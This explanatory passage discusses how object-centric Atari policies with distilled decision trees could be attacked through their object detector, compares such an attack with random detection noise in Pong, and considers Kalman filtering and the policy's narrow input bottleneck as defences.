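OCAtari works only because Atari games keep their objects' positions in memory. A robot with a camera would need a detector, usually another neural network, to find the objects, and an attacker could alter the detector's input pixels. A gradient attack is of little use against the tree that makes the decision, but it can target the detector. The attacker could read the tree to find which quantity it tests and at what threshold, then use the fast gradient sign method to push the detector's estimate of that quantity, such as the ball's height, across the threshold. Whether this would take a larger ε than an attack on an ordinary Pong network depends on how sensitive the detector is to changes in its pixels, which the OCAtari experiments can't measure.

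Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection with random errors, making the extractor miss an object 5% of the time and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. Policies trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. These policies used the small network to choose their actions, so the test does not show how the distilled trees would perform, and they could do worse because of their hard thresholds.

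By a rough calculation, an attacker could do much more harm than this noise. The Pong paddle is 16 pixels high. If the policy keeps the paddle's centre level with the reported height of the ball, and we ignore the ball's size, the agent misses only when the paddle is more than 8 pixels off. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels exceeds that in less than 1% of frames, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel as the paddle moves. An attacker who makes the reported height 10 pixels too high in every frame would make the agent miss every time.

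Delfosse and colleagues suggest handling noisy detection with a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its earlier movement and combines the prediction with each new reading. This would smooth out random errors and soften a sudden jump, but it would not remove a constant offset, because a ball that is always detected 10 pixels too high still moves like a real ball.

The bottleneck does narrow what an attacker can achieve. In the corrected Pong policy, altered pixels, including those in the score display, the background or the opponent, affect the action only if they change the reported position of the ball or of the agent's own paddle. The racing program had a similar advantage with its two sensors. The owner also knows which readings are worth checking against an independent sensor.
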